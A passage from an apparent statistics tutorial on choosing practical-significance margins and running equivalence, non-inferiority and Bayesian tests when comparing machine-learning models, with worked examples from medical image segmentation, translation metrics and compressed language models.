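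Metrics designed to imitate human vision usually match people's judgements better than PSNR does, but they are less dependable for small differences. Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues (2026), in *JPEG AIC2026*, applied 36 quality metrics to 9,618 compressed images whose distortion increased in steps of about 0.2 JND, as estimated by a metric rather than by human viewers. The metrics disagreed more when the steps were smaller.

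Even a reliable just-noticeable difference (JND) applies to a pair of images, while a margin usually applies to a mean over many images. Two models can therefore differ by far less than one JND on average and still produce visibly different results on a few images.

### How far experts disagree

Hossain and Khan compared the difference between two decoders with the disagreement between experts outlining the same tumour. Hirsch, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Radiologist-Level Performance by Using Deep Learning for Segmentation of Breast Cancers*, had already used such disagreement to set formal bounds. Four radiologists each outlined 250 breast cancers on MRI scans. The researchers scored each radiologist against the area that the other three had all marked, and scored their network against the same four references.

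The radiologists' median Dice scores were 0.69, 0.84, 0.78 and 0.84, while the network scored 0.76 or 0.77 against every reference. Hirsch and colleagues used the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring radiologists as the bounds for equivalence. The network did significantly better than the lowest and significantly worse than the highest (p < 0.001 for both), so they concluded that it was equivalent to the radiologists.

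Bounds of 0.69 and 0.84 are wide. Networks scoring 0.70 and 0.83 would both count as equivalent to a radiologist, although few people would call them equivalent to each other. The bounds get wider if one of the experts is careless, which makes the test easier to pass. They also depend on how the researchers build the reference. The lowest-scoring radiologist tended to draw large outlines, which scored badly when the reference was the area that three colleagues had all marked. When the reference was everything that any of the three had marked, the same radiologist did better than the network.

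Despite the similar medians, the network also failed badly more often than the radiologists. Its 5th percentile was 0.21, compared with 0.43 for the radiologists.

Using disagreement on single scans as a margin for a mean has a more basic problem. If an expert draws tumours slightly too large on some scans and slightly too small on others, the errors in volume largely cancel out in the mean over many patients. A network that draws every tumour 5% too small may stay within the experts' disagreement on each scan, but its errors don't cancel because they are all in the same direction.

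### What happens at the next step

A difference in image quality may matter only if it changes what a doctor or another program does with the image. Doctors often inject a contrast agent before a breast MRI scan to make tumours stand out. Brock, Markale and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of dominant sequence artifacts on generative AI for virtual contrast-enhancement*, trained a network to predict the contrast image from scans taken without the agent. They trained one version on all the slices and another on all but the 11% with severe artefacts (false bright or dark areas).

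| Measure | Trained without severe artefacts | Trained on all slices | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM, whole image (higher is better) | 0.849 | 0.843 | < 0.001 |
| Mean squared error, whole image (lower is better) | 0.0066 | 0.0065 | 0.087 |
| Mismatch in brightness around the lesion (lower is better) | 0.293 | 0.277 | 0.117 |
| Relative height of the lesion's brightness peak | 0.615 | 0.630 | 0.132 |

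The mean paired difference in SSIM over 216 examinations was 0.0065 (95% confidence interval 0.0057 to 0.0073). Brock and colleagues report a $d_{av}$ of 0.20 and describe the improvement as very limited. The interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.006 for the paired differences, so $d_z$ would be about 1.1, which is large by Cohen's cut-offs.

The results for the lesions are more useful than either effect size. Neither lesion measure differed significantly between the versions. Three readers compared 61 lesions. Two more often preferred the version with the lower SSIM, by 31 to 13 and 28 to 18, and the third preferred each version 12 times. SSIM is calculated over the whole image, and a lesion is usually only a small part of it.

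Measurements at a later step tend to be noisier and come from fewer cases. The readers often disagreed, and the confidence interval for the difference in brightness mismatch between the two versions runs from −0.011 to 0.043. The upper end is about 15% of the average mismatch, so the study doesn't establish that the two versions show lesions equally well. It also didn't test whether radiologists would find more cancers with one version than the other.

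The same loss in Dice can matter for one later step and not for another. Suppose a network's outline lies entirely inside the tumour but contains only 80% of its volume. Then

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2 \times 0.8}{1 + 0.8} = 0.89.$$

An outline with the right volume, but shifted so that 11% of it lies outside the tumour, also has a Dice of 0.89. The first outline would mislead a doctor who tracks tumour growth, but the second would not. A doctor who aims radiation at the tumour would have trouble with both.

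### Which output people prefer

Another approach is to find out how large a difference in a metric has to be before people usually agree with the metric about which system is better. In *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) did this for machine translation, using human ratings for 6,530 pairs of translation systems. They grouped pairs with similar score differences, counted how often the metric and the human raters favoured the same system, and fitted a curve to the results. The table gives the difference in score needed for each level of agreement. COMET-22 and CometKiwi-22 are neural networks that estimate translation quality, and CometKiwi-22 does so without comparing the output to a human translation.

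| Metric | 60% agreement | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.78 | 1.39 | 2.34 | Never |
| COMET-22 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

A researcher who wants 80% agreement would therefore need a lead of 2.34 points in BLEU but only 0.56 in COMET-22.

These thresholds don't apply equally to all comparisons. A two-point lead in BLEU agreed with the human ratings about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time when different teams had built the systems. Few of the systems were large language models, which may behave differently. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared nine systems and found that their scores on metrics that need no human translation spanned only about 3–6% of the scale, while human ratings spanned about 12%. When scores are this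 close together, small fluctuations can change the ranking.

Agreement also measures whether people and the metric favour the same system, not how much better people think it is. If they agree 80% of the time, the metric is fairly reliable for a difference of that size, but people may still consider the improvement too small to pay for.

### What the better model costs

If the better model is more expensive, the margin can be the gain at which it pays for itself. Suppose it costs $C$ more per year, handles $N$ cases, and saves an amount $v$ for every error it avoids. The accuracy gain has to be at least

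$$\text{margin} = \frac{C}{N v}.$$

If one model costs $50,000 more per year than the other and each avoided error saves $2, it must lower the error rate by 2.5 percentage points to break even on a million cases a year, or by 0.25 points on ten million. If the extra cost is instead a tenth of a cent per case, the break-even reduction is 0.05 points for any number of cases.

A cheaper model can be the better choice even if it performs slightly worse, as long as the difference is within the margin. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to adjust a loudspeaker in response to requests such as "make it warmer". In a blind test with 11 listeners and 30 requests, it scored 3.04 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.92 for the much larger GPT-4o mini. The researchers treated differences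 of up to 0.25 points as unimportant and concluded that the models were equivalent, which favours the small one because it is cheaper to run.

However, they defended their margin as stricter than a common rule of thumb rather than deriving it from costs. That rule, half the standard deviation of the ratings, would have allowed a margin of 0.44 points. It depends on how much ratings vary, not on whether a listener would mind the difference.

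The harm an error does is difficult to quantify, especially in medicine, and some errors do more harm than others. Williams advises researchers to consider the relative importance of false positives and false negatives. Suppose one program for detecting malaria misses 10 infected cells and raises 90 false alarms, while another misses 50 and raises 50 false alarms. Both make 100 errors, so their accuracy is equal, but a clinic would probably prefer the first.

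### Default margins

Researchers who have none of this information sometimes use a default. Williams mentions two: one percentage point of accuracy, if knowledge of the problem supports it, and a tenth of the standard deviation of the paired differences.

Williams points out that lowering the error rate by one percentage point removes a fifth of the errors if the rate is 5%, but only a twenty-fifth if it is 25%, and he considers the second improvement much less important. His view is reasonable if users need the error rate to fall below some level before they can trust the system. But both improvements avoid ten errors per thousand cases, so they are worth the same to someone who pays a fixed amount for each error.

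The second default comes from Cohen's cut-off of 0.2 for a small effect, which it halves. It treats any difference with a $d_z$ between −0.1 and 0.1 as unimportant, so it has all the faults of $d_z$. The margin shrinks when two models differ consistently and grows when their differences vary, as these reconstructed values show:

| Comparison | Mean difference | Standard deviation of the differences | Default margin |
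|---|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI, SSIM | 0.0065 | 0.006 | 0.0006 |
| White blood cells, Dice | −0.0075 | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| Breast lesions on ultrasound, Dice | 0.0346 | 0.14 | 0.014 |

The gain in SSIM is about eleven times the default margin, but Brock and colleagues found no sign that it improved the lesions in the images. The margin for Dice is seven times as large in one study as in the other, for reasons unrelated to what a doctor needs.

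The default margin can also be larger than any difference the two models could show. If two classifiers disagree on 0.5% of cases, the standard deviation of their paired differences is about 0.07, so the margin is about 0.7 percentage points. But their accuracies can't differ by more than 0.5 points, even if one classifier is right every time they disagree, so under the default they would count as practically equivalent whatever the results.

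### When tiny differences matter

Half a percentage point can be important if the classifier screens millions of people, so a margin that excludes tiny differences may exclude real benefits. Medicine provides a much-discussed example of a tiny difference, which Neumann, Plastino and colleagues (2020) retell in *Is p-value < 0.05 enough?* from a 2012 article by Sullivan and Feinn. A trial followed more than 22,000 people for about five years to test whether aspirin prevents heart attacks. Heart attacks were less common with aspirin (p < 0.00001), the trial ended early, and aspirin became a recommended treatment. But the effect size was extremely small, and many people who took aspirin on this advice risked side effects without gaining any benefit. Other studies found even smaller effects, and the recommendation has since changed.

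Neumann and colleagues use the trial as a warning against relying on p-values, but an extremely small effect size is not enough reason to reject a treatment either. Suppose a drug reduces the risk of a heart attack over five years from 2% to 1%. Cohen's $d$ is about 0.08, far below the cut-off for a small effect, and 99 of every 100 people who take the drug get no benefit. Yet it prevents 10,000 heart attacks for every million people who take it. Whether doctors should recommend it depends on how many serious side effects it causes in the same million, which $d$ does not measure.

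The same arithmetic applies to models. Improving accuracy by 0.1 percentage points over ten million cases gives 10,000 more correct answers. If the two models disagree on 2% of cases, a test set needs about 157,000 cases for an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. A researcher who distrusts small significant differences on large test sets would therefore have to ignore the evidence needed to detect such an improvement.

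The 10,000 is a net gain, though. If the models disagree on 2% of cases, the more accurate model is right on 105,000 cases that the other gets wrong, and wrong on 95,000 that the other gets right. If those 95,000 include more of the serious errors, the more accurate model could do more harm. A large count also isn't enough to justify a change, because almost any difference looks important when multiplied by ten million, and the extra cost of running the better model can grow with the number of cases too.

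Small gains can also accumulate. Suppose a program follows a cell through 1,000 frames of video, and losing the cell in any frame ruins the result. If the errors are independent, a program that is right 99.8% of the time in each frame succeeds on 14% of videos, while one that is right 99.9% of the time succeeds on 37%. With a margin of one percentage point, the programs would count as equivalent on accuracy per frame but not on the share of videos completed.

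Gains from successive improvements are less certain to add up. A developer who makes 20 changes that each add 0.001 to Dice might gain 0.02 in total, but would reject every change if each had to add at least 0.01. But several changes may fix the same images, and some apparent gains may be due to chance or to variation between training runs. The developer can avoid both problems by testing the final version against the original and applying the 0.01 minimum to the total gain.

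Rare but severe failures need a separate margin. In the earlier example of a model that finds a missed tumour on 1% of scans, the mean Dice rises by only 0.008, which many researchers would call negligible. Lowering the margin for the mean enough for 0.008 to count would make trivial differences count too, such as a few voxels on every scan. A margin for the share of tumours missed, which here falls by one percentage point, avoids this problem. A large test set also helps to detect such failures. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 cases, a set of 500 will probably contain none, while a set of 50,000 will contain about 50.

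### Choosing the margin before seeing the results

The margin depends on how the model will be used, so no single margin for Dice, PSNR or accuracy suits every use. A gain of 0.1 percentage points gives a national screening programme 10,000 more correct answers, but it gives a clinic with 5,000 scans a year only five. A margin copied from another paper is suitable only to the extent that the two uses are similar.

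A margin can be justified in so many ways that researchers could easily find one that suits their results. Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, asked 47 people to rate how closely the answers of ten language models matched expert answers. Eight of the models scored within 2.9 points of each other on a 100-point scale. With a margin of five points, all 28 pairs of these models were equivalent, but with three points only 24 were. Aledhari and colleagues say they specified the five-point margin in advance. Without that commitment, a researcher could choose between two reasonable-sounding margins after seeing how many pairs were equivalent under each.

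The loudspeaker study's conclusion depends on its margin in the same way. Stylianou and colleagues used an interval of 0.002 to 0.229 for the difference in ratings, so the models counted as equivalent with their margin of 0.25 but would not have with a margin of 0.2. If researchers could always set the margin just outside the interval, every pair of models would pass, however different they were, and passing would provide no evidence of equivalence.

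Researchers can choose a margin in advance by using images outside the test set to estimate how much experts disagree, or how a lower Dice score affects tumour volume. Hirsch and colleagues took their bounds of 0.69 and 0.84 from the same 250 cancers on which they tested the network, so they could not have known the bounds beforehand. A model with several uses can have a different margin for each. Readers can also apply their own margin for a use the researchers didn't consider, provided the paper reports the mean difference and its confidence interval in the metric's own units.

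## Tests that include a threshold

Once researchers have chosen a margin, they can test against it instead of against zero. An equivalence test can show that a difference is smaller than the margin, and a minimum-effect test can show that it is larger. Both use the same paired differences as the t-test.

### The equivalence test

A large p-value from a t-test can't show that two models are equally good, so an equivalence test swaps the hypotheses around. Its null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least as large as the margin $m$, in favour of either model, so the researcher needs evidence before calling the models equivalent. The standard procedure is a pair of one-sided tests, often abbreviated to TOST, which Hait (2026), in *When Is a Relevance Threshold Statistically Resolvable?*, traces to Schuirmann (1987). It splits the null hypothesis into two:

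1. The true difference is $-m$ or lower.
2. The true difference is $m$ or higher.

Each has its own t statistic, where SE is the standard error $s/\sqrt{N}$:

$$t_1 = \frac{\bar d + m}{\text{SE}}, \qquad t_2 = \frac{\bar d - m}{\text{SE}}.$$

On a large test set, the researcher rejects hypothesis 1 at the 0.05 level if $t_1$ is above 1.645, and hypothesis 2 if $t_2$ is below −1.645. The models count as equivalent only if the researcher rejects both hypotheses, so the p-value for the whole procedure is the larger of the two tests' p-values.

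The Dice scores of the two segmentation networks differ by 0.001 on average, and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.02. On 100 images, the standard error is 0.002. With a margin of 0.005, $t_1$ is 3.0 and $t_2$ is −2.0. The larger p-value is 0.024, so the networks are equivalent within 0.005.

Rearranging the two conditions gives

$$\bar d - 1.645\,\text{SE} > -m \quad \text{and} \quad \bar d + 1.645\,\text{SE} < m.$$

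The left-hand sides are the two ends of a 90% confidence interval, so the models pass exactly when that interval lies between $-m$ and $m$. Here it runs from −0.0023 to 0.0043. The level is 90% because each one-sided test leaves 5% in one tail. The false positive rate is at most 5%, since the true difference can't be both below $-m$ and above $m$.

On 10,000 images, the same two networks would be significantly different (p = 5.8 × 10⁻⁷) and also equivalent, because the 90% confidence interval for the difference, 0.0007 to 0.0013, lies within the margin. Hait proves that if the true difference is between zero and the margin, the probability of getting both results approaches 1 as the test set grows. A stricter significance level doesn't prevent this, because it only requires more evidence that the difference isn't zero.

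Hait also considers many comparisons whose true differences, in standard deviations, follow a normal curve around zero with a spread of 0.3. If the margin is 0.2, about half of the true differences are smaller than the margin. Among significant results, that share is only about 15% when each test has 37 cases, because small tests mostly detect large differences. The share climbs back towards one half as the tests get larger, so significance on a very large test set does almost nothing to filter out trivial differences.

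### Minimum-effect and non-inferiority tests

Two models can fail an equivalence test because there are too few images, so failing doesn't show that the difference matters. To show that it does, researchers can use a minimum-effect test, whose null hypothesis is that the true difference is no larger than the margin. They reject this hypothesis when the whole confidence interval lies beyond the margin. A 95% interval keeps the false positive rate at or below 5%, whichever model is ahead.

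A developer who wants to replace a model with a cheaper one just needs to know that the cheaper one isn't much worse. A non-inferiority test covers cases like this, where only one direction matters, and uses hypothesis 1 alone. The cheaper model passes if the lower end of the 90% interval for its lead is above $-m$.

In the loudspeaker study by Stylianou and colleagues, whether the small model was equivalent to GPT-4o mini depended on the margin. The small model would have passed a non-inferiority test with any margin, because that test uses only the lower end of the interval for the small model's lead, and that end was 0.002 points, above zero. Non-inferiority was enough to justify using the small model.

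The table combines the t-test with the equivalence test. The example intervals are at the 95% level for A's lead over B, and the equivalence margin is 0.005.

| t-test | Equivalence test | Example | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | Equivalent | 0.001 to 0.003 | A is better, but by too little to matter |
| Significant | Not equivalent | 0.002 to 0.008 | A is better, and the difference may matter |
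| Not significant | Equivalent | −0.002 to 0.003 | Any difference is too small to matter |
| Not significant | Not equivalent | −0.003 to 0.009 | Undecided |

A minimum-effect test can settle some cases in the second row. The interval in the example starts below 0.005, so the difference might still be too small to matter.

Suppose the 90% interval for A's lead in mean Dice runs from 0.006 to 0.008, with an estimate of 0.007. A hospital with a margin of 0.01 would conclude that the models are equivalent (p = 4 × 10⁻⁷). Another hospital, with a margin of 0.005, would conclude from the same images that A is better by an amount that matters (p = 0.0005). With a margin of 0.007, the data would support neither conclusion. The p-value against zero is about 10⁻³⁰ in all three cases because it doesn't depend on the margin.

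### A significant difference inside the margin

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) ran both kinds of test on the same data. It tested six language models on four safety benchmarks, which cover bias, truthfulness, flattery of the user's opinions, and whether the model refuses the right requests. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that wrap a model in extra steps. One scaffold, ReAct, has the model reason in stages and lets it use simple tools such as a calculator.

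Across 60,112 scored responses, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% of answers through the ReAct scaffold. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.017 after correcting for tests of three scaffolds). But Gringras had registered a margin of two percentage points before collecting the data, and the 90% interval, −1.19 to −0.30 points, lies inside it. Another scaffold, map-reduce, which splits each question into parts, lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points. Its 95% interval, −8.1 to −6.4 points, lies entirely beyond the margin, so it would pass a minimum-effect test.

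Gringras calls the ReAct effect practically negligible, but that conclusion depends on accepting two points as the margin. By the study's calculation, ReAct produces one more unsafe answer for every 133 questions, or about 7,500 more in a million. A company that answers millions of questions a day might want a smaller margin.

The equivalence also applies only to an average over six models and four benchmarks. With ReAct, the share of safe answers rose by 2.4 points for Llama 4 and fell by 2.8 points for Mistral Large 2, both more than the margin. When Gringras tested ReAct, map-reduce and a third scaffold separately on each benchmark, only 4 of the 12 comparisons were equivalent. Some of the other eight may have had too few questions to show equivalence, but some differences were clearly large. The third scaffold, in which a second copy of the model criticises the first one's answer, raised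 the truthfulness score by 4.1 points, although its pooled effect of −0.8 points was equivalent to zero.

### The Bayesian version

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that the true difference is inside the margin, which none of these tests does. The analyst starts from a prior distribution, which describes what differences were plausible beforehand, and combines it with the data to get a posterior distribution for the true mean difference. Williams uses a prior that favours no particular value. The posterior is then a t distribution centred at $\bar d$ with a scale of $s/\sqrt{N}$, and on a large test set it is practically normal.

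The analyst also sets a region of practical equivalence, the range from $-m$ to $m$. It divides the area under the posterior into three probabilities:

- A is better by more than the margin.
- The models are practically equivalent.
- B is better by more than the margin.

If one of these probabilities reaches a threshold such as 0.95, the analyst accepts the corresponding conclusion. Otherwise, the comparison is undecided. Williams recommends this approach to machine-learning researchers, following *Time for a change*, a tutorial by Benavoli and colleagues.

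His worked example uses video from a study of three mice. For each second, a classifier decides whether a given mouse is visible. Williams scored each classifier by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. The test set has 20,343 examples, each covering one mouse for one second. Because neighbouring seconds are so similar, he averaged the scores for each mouse in each clip, which left 176 observations. He set the region with the default rule of a tenth of the standard deviation of the paired differences. The table compares logistic regression, a simple classifier, with two others.

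| Rival classifier | Logistic regression better | Equivalent | Rival better | p-value (t-test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Small neural network | 0.326 | 0.660 | 0.014 | 0.38 |

Logistic regression is practically better than the support vector machine, and the comparison with the neural network is undecided. Williams notes that the result for the support vector machine is misleading because its raw outputs are known to make poor probabilities. When he rescaled every classifier's outputs to correct for this, that comparison became undecided too, so even a posterior probability of 1.0 can be misleading if the score it is based on is poor.

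The comparison with the neural network could not have shown equivalence with only 176 observations. The standard error is 0.075 standard deviations, so even if the observed difference had been zero, the region from −0.1 to 0.1 would have held only about 81% of the posterior. Williams would have needed at least 385 observations to reach a probability of 0.95. An equivalence test has a similar limit, because it can't show equivalence when the 90% interval is wider than the region.

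For right-or-wrong answers, Williams uses a Bayesian form of McNemar's test. On the 1,000 Danish and English sentence pairs, the ordinary test gave a significant result (p = 0.045), but the Bayesian result is inconclusive, with a probability of 0.571 that the graph network is practically better than the language model and 0.429 that they are equivalent. However, Williams counts the models as equivalent if each accounts for 45% to 55% of the pairs that only one model got right. There were 357 such pairs, so accuracy gaps of up to about 3.6 percentage points count as no difference. If the margin were one point, the probability that the graph network is practically better would be about 0.94, just short of the threshold for a decision.

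With a flat prior and a large test set, the Bayesian rule and the equivalence test rarely disagree. The Bayesian rule is slightly stricter because it allows 5% of the probability beyond the margin in both tails together, while the equivalence test allows up to 5% in each. For the interval of 0.006 to 0.008, the probability of equivalence is above 0.999 with a margin of 0.01, and the probability that A is practically better is 0.9995 with a margin of 0.005. The Bayesian result is easier to state but depends just as much on the margin.

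The second-generation p-value, which Blume and colleagues proposed in 2018, is the share of the confidence interval that overlaps the region from $-m$ to $m$. Despite its name, it isn't a probability. A value of 0 means the whole interval is outside the region, 1 means it is entirely inside, and anything between is inconclusive. For the interval of 0.006 to 0.008, the value is 1 with a margin of 0.01, 0 with a margin of 0.005, and 0.25 with a margin of 0.0065. If the interval is more than twice as wide as the region, a correction raises the value to as much as 0.5, so that very imprecise data don't look like evidence of a difference.

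### How many test cases an equivalence test needs

Developers often compress a language model, for example by storing its weights with fewer bits, and then announce that it is as accurate as before. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 such announcements and found that none had stated a numerical margin in advance. Singh also calculated how many questions an equivalence test would need.

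The calculation starts from two models whose true difference is zero. They pass if $\bar d$ is within $m - 1.645\,\text{SE}$ of zero. If $\Phi(x)$ is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of $x$, the probability of passing is

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\text{SE}} - 1.645\right) - 1.$$

For this to be 0.80, $\Phi$ has to be 0.90, which happens when its argument is 1.282. So $m/\text{SE}$ must be 1.645 + 1.282, or about 2.93. Substituting $s/\sqrt{N}$ for the standard error gives

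$$N = \left(\frac{2.93\,s}{m}\right)^2.$$

When each answer is scored as right or wrong, $d^2$ is 1 if the models disagree on a question and 0 if they don't. If the true difference is zero, $s^2$ is therefore the rate of disagreement.

MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Singh found that a compressed model and its original typically disagree about which answer is right on 14% of the questions. With a margin of two percentage points, the formula gives about 3,000 questions, but Singh reports 2,164 because the paper uses 0.842 in place of 1.282. That would be correct if only one of the two one-sided tests could fail. When the true difference is zero, each test fails about 20% of the time with 2,164 questions, so the power is about 60%, not the 80% that the paper states. The figure of 2,164 is correct for a non-inferiority test, which uses only one one-sided test.

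Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed. A margin of one point requires about 12,000 questions, most of the 14,042 in the MMLU test set. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is harder than MMLU but requires only about a third as many, because compressed models disagree with their originals on fewer than 5% of its questions.

Singh also ran both tests on 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. Among 1,398 older comparisons, 4.9% were equivalent within two points, 26.5% were significantly different, and 69.2% were neither. Among 309 newer ones, the shares were 17.2%, 6.1% and 77.7%. By these counts, only 11 comparisons were both significantly different and equivalent. That combination is typical of very large test sets, but most of these comparisons used the smaller test set of a single MMLU subject, so the usual result was neither.

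Even a well-supported finding of equivalence applies only to average accuracy. In 145 of the comparisons the two models had the same accuracy, but in 128 of these they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, with 198 questions, compression turned 34 right answers wrong and 34 wrong answers right, a change that a user who relies on particular answers would notice.

### Differences close to the margin

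The formula assumes a true difference of zero. If the true difference is $\delta$, the estimate has to be precise enough to separate $\delta$ from the nearer end of the margin, and unless $\delta$ is very small the number of cases becomes

$$N = \left(\frac{2.49\,s}{m - |\delta|}\right)^2.$$

The table shows the result for the two segmentation networks, with a standard deviation of 0.02 and a margin of 0.005.

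| True difference in Dice | Images for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 137 |
| 0.002 | 275 |
| 0.004 | 2,470 |
| 0.0049 | 247,000 |

A minimum-effect test has the same problem on the other side of the margin. If the true difference is exactly 0.005, the result will be undecided more than nine times in ten, however many images the researcher adds.

Hait shows that no cleverer method can avoid this. Suppose a researcher wants to distinguish a true difference 10% below the margin from one 10% above it, here 0.0045 from 0.0055. There are two possible errors, calling the smaller difference important and calling the larger one negligible. For any method, the probabilities of these errors add up to at least

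$$2\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.1\,m}{\text{SE}}\right)\right].$$

With 1,000 images, the sum of the two error probabilities is at least 0.43, compared with 1 for a researcher who ignores the data and always gives the same verdict. With 10,000 images, the minimum falls to about 0.01. Reliability depends on the margin divided by the standard error, so a margin one-tenth as large needs a hundred times as many images for the same reliability.

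This limits the tests but often matters little for the decision. A Dice gain of 0.0049 is almost as useful to a user as one of 0.0051, so little is lost by choosing either model when the true difference is close to the margin. The estimate and its interval will show that the difference is close to the margin. The limit matters more when a regulator or a contract attaches a large consequence to a fixed threshold. Hait acknowledges that a hard threshold can describe value poorly, and that some problems call for a gradual measure of loss instead.

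### Margins taken from the results

A more serious objection is that researchers can choose the margin to suit the result. The error rates of all these tests are derived for a margin that doesn't depend on the data, and Hait notes that taking it from the same data adds selection effects.

Singh made a mistake of this kind and documented it. The audit plan set a margin of two points, or the announcement's own margin if it gave one. Singh at first used the largest loss of accuracy that each source reported as its margin, but those losses were results that nobody had chosen as limits. This raised the number of announcements based on too few questions from one to five, and another correction then lowered it to four. Singh later withdrew the analysis and returned to two points for every source, which brought the number back to one out of 11.

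Researchers can also report the smallest margin the data would support instead of choosing one. Ferrara (2026) did this in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, a study of whether language models can tell when someone has altered their internal activity. The experiment changed a model's internal values during some runs but not others, and each time the model was asked whether anything had changed. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a random altered run gets a higher score for "something changed" than a random unaltered one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

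Over 11,216 pairs of runs from two models, AUROC was about 0.5007. On a related measure, $d'$, where guessing gives 0, the 95% interval ran from 0.0017 to 0.0062, so the models did significantly better than chance. The smallest margin at which an equivalence test succeeds is

$$|\bar d| + 1.645\,\text{SE},$$

which is the end of the 90% interval farther from zero. Ferrara reports that the advantage over guessing is below 0.11 percentage points of AUROC at the 0.05 level, and below 0.15 points at p < 0.0001. An advantage of a tenth of a point would put about one more pair in a thousand in the right order, and Ferrara argues that nobody could base a monitoring system on that.

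The estimate is precise for one way of scoring, but the bound covers only sampling error, which matters far less than the choice of scoring. Ferrara left out the pairs that contained unreadable answers. Counting those answers as no sign of a change would also be reasonable, and it moves $d'$ from 0.0039 to −0.1217. If AUROC moved in proportion, it would end up about two points below chance, far outside the bound of 0.15.

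Reporting the smallest margin that the data support prevents a researcher from picking a convenient one. But it is weaker evidence than passing a test with a margin chosen beforehand, because every dataset supports some margin. Someone still has to argue that differences smaller than the reported margin are unimportant.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, report several null results in this form. They studied the effect of replacing a language model that grades research proposals with a newer version. In two model families, the average grade on a set of reference proposals shifted by about 0.3 standard deviations, up in one and down in the other. To test whether the versions differed only in knowledge, they gave both the same background facts. This reduced the gap by 0.060 standard deviations (95% interval −0.039 to 0.158), and they state that equivalence testing excludes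 effects of 0.143 or larger.

The figure of 0.143 is the upper end of the 90% interval, so it comes from the data. It supports the conclusion that shared facts don't close the gap, but it doesn't show that the facts have a negligible effect, because a reduction of 0.14 would remove nearly half of a gap of 0.3.

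## What a large test set leaves unmeasured

The t-test, the equivalence test and the confidence interval all rely on the standard error, $s/\sqrt{N}$. This formula assumes that the $N$ images are independent, but slices from the same patient are not. It also covers only the error from sampling the test images. Retraining the networks, correcting wrong labels or switching to a noisier scanner can change the result by more than the formula allows for, however large $N$ is.

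### Correlated images

Neighbouring slices of a brain scan show nearly the same tissue, so if one network outlines a tumour better than another on one slice, it will probably do so on the next. The same applies to patches from one photograph and frames from one video.

The effective sample size is the number of independent images that would carry as much information as the correlated ones. Suppose each patient supplies $m$ slices, and let $\rho$ now stand for the correlation between the paired differences on two slices from the same patient. The variance of the mean difference is then $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times what it would be for independent slices, so

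$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With 2,000 slices from 20 patients, $m$ is 100. If $\rho$ is 0.3, the denominator is 30.7 and the slices provide about as much information as 65 independent ones. The table shows how often a t-test that treats all 2,000 slices as independent would find a significant difference between two equally good models.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Effective sample size | False positives at the 0.05 level |
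|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 1,005 | 16% |
| 0.05 | 336 | 42% |
| 0.1 | 183 | 55% |
| 0.3 | 65 | 72% |

Taking more slices from the same patients hardly increases the effective sample size. With 4,000 slices from the 20 patients and a $\rho$ of 0.3, it rises from 65 to 66, and it cannot exceed 20/0.3, or about 67. With 4,000 slices from 40 patients, it doubles from 65 to 130.

The relevant correlation is between the differences in the two networks' scores across a patient's slices, which can be lower than the correlation between the scores themselves. If a patient's tumour is equally hard for both networks, subtracting one score from the other removes the effect of that difficulty. But if only one network misses the tumour, it will probably miss it on many slices, and the differences will be strongly correlated.

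In *Camyla*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested slices of medical scans as if they were independent. Camyla uses language models to design segmentation networks, train them and write papers about them without human help. The researchers ran it twice on 31 medical datasets, and in 40 cases it beat the best existing network by their criteria. For scans made of slices, they ran a Wilcoxon test across all slices that contained the structure of interest. They call this standard practice, and acknowledge that correlation between neighbouring slices may make the p-values slightly too small.

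Treating slices from the same scan as independent may greatly overstate significance. On one collection of 70 brain scans, a Camyla network had a mean Dice 0.0059 higher than its rival's, and the test on 1,242 slices gave p = 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁴, which corresponds to a $z$ of 7.5. In the datasets of flat images, about a fifth of the images are used for testing, so these slices probably come from about 14 scans, with about 89 slices each. If the correlation $\rho$ between slices from the same scan were 0.05, $z$ would fall to about 3.2 and the p-value would rise to about 0.001. If $\rho$ were 0.3, the p-value would be about 0.15. Gao and colleagues note that 20 of the 40 results remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, which accounts for the number of tests but not for correlation between slices.

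On 374 X-ray images, the Camyla network's mean Dice was 0.0003 lower than its rival's, yet a Wilcoxon test gave p = 8 × 10⁻⁵. The test doesn't compare means, so the small p-value probably reflects asymmetry in the per-image differences.

In *Brain tumor segmentation using a combination of graph cut and optimized U-Net*, Mostafa, Mabrouk and colleagues (2026) compared a U-Net whose layer sizes came from an automated search with one they had tuned by hand. Mean Dice was 0.9132 for the automated version and 0.8350 for the hand-tuned one, and a Wilcoxon test on 191 slices gave p < 0.001. But the slices came from only 12 patients, so they call the p-values and effect sizes exploratory and say that future studies should run the test on patients rather than slices.

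With a $\rho$ of 0.3, those 191 slices would be worth about 35 independent ones. A test on 12 patients could still have been convincing. If the new network had done better for all 12, the signed-rank p-value would have been 0.0005. The paper also doesn't explain why the test used only 191 slices, when the test set has 442 and leaving out the 110 without a tumour still leaves 332.

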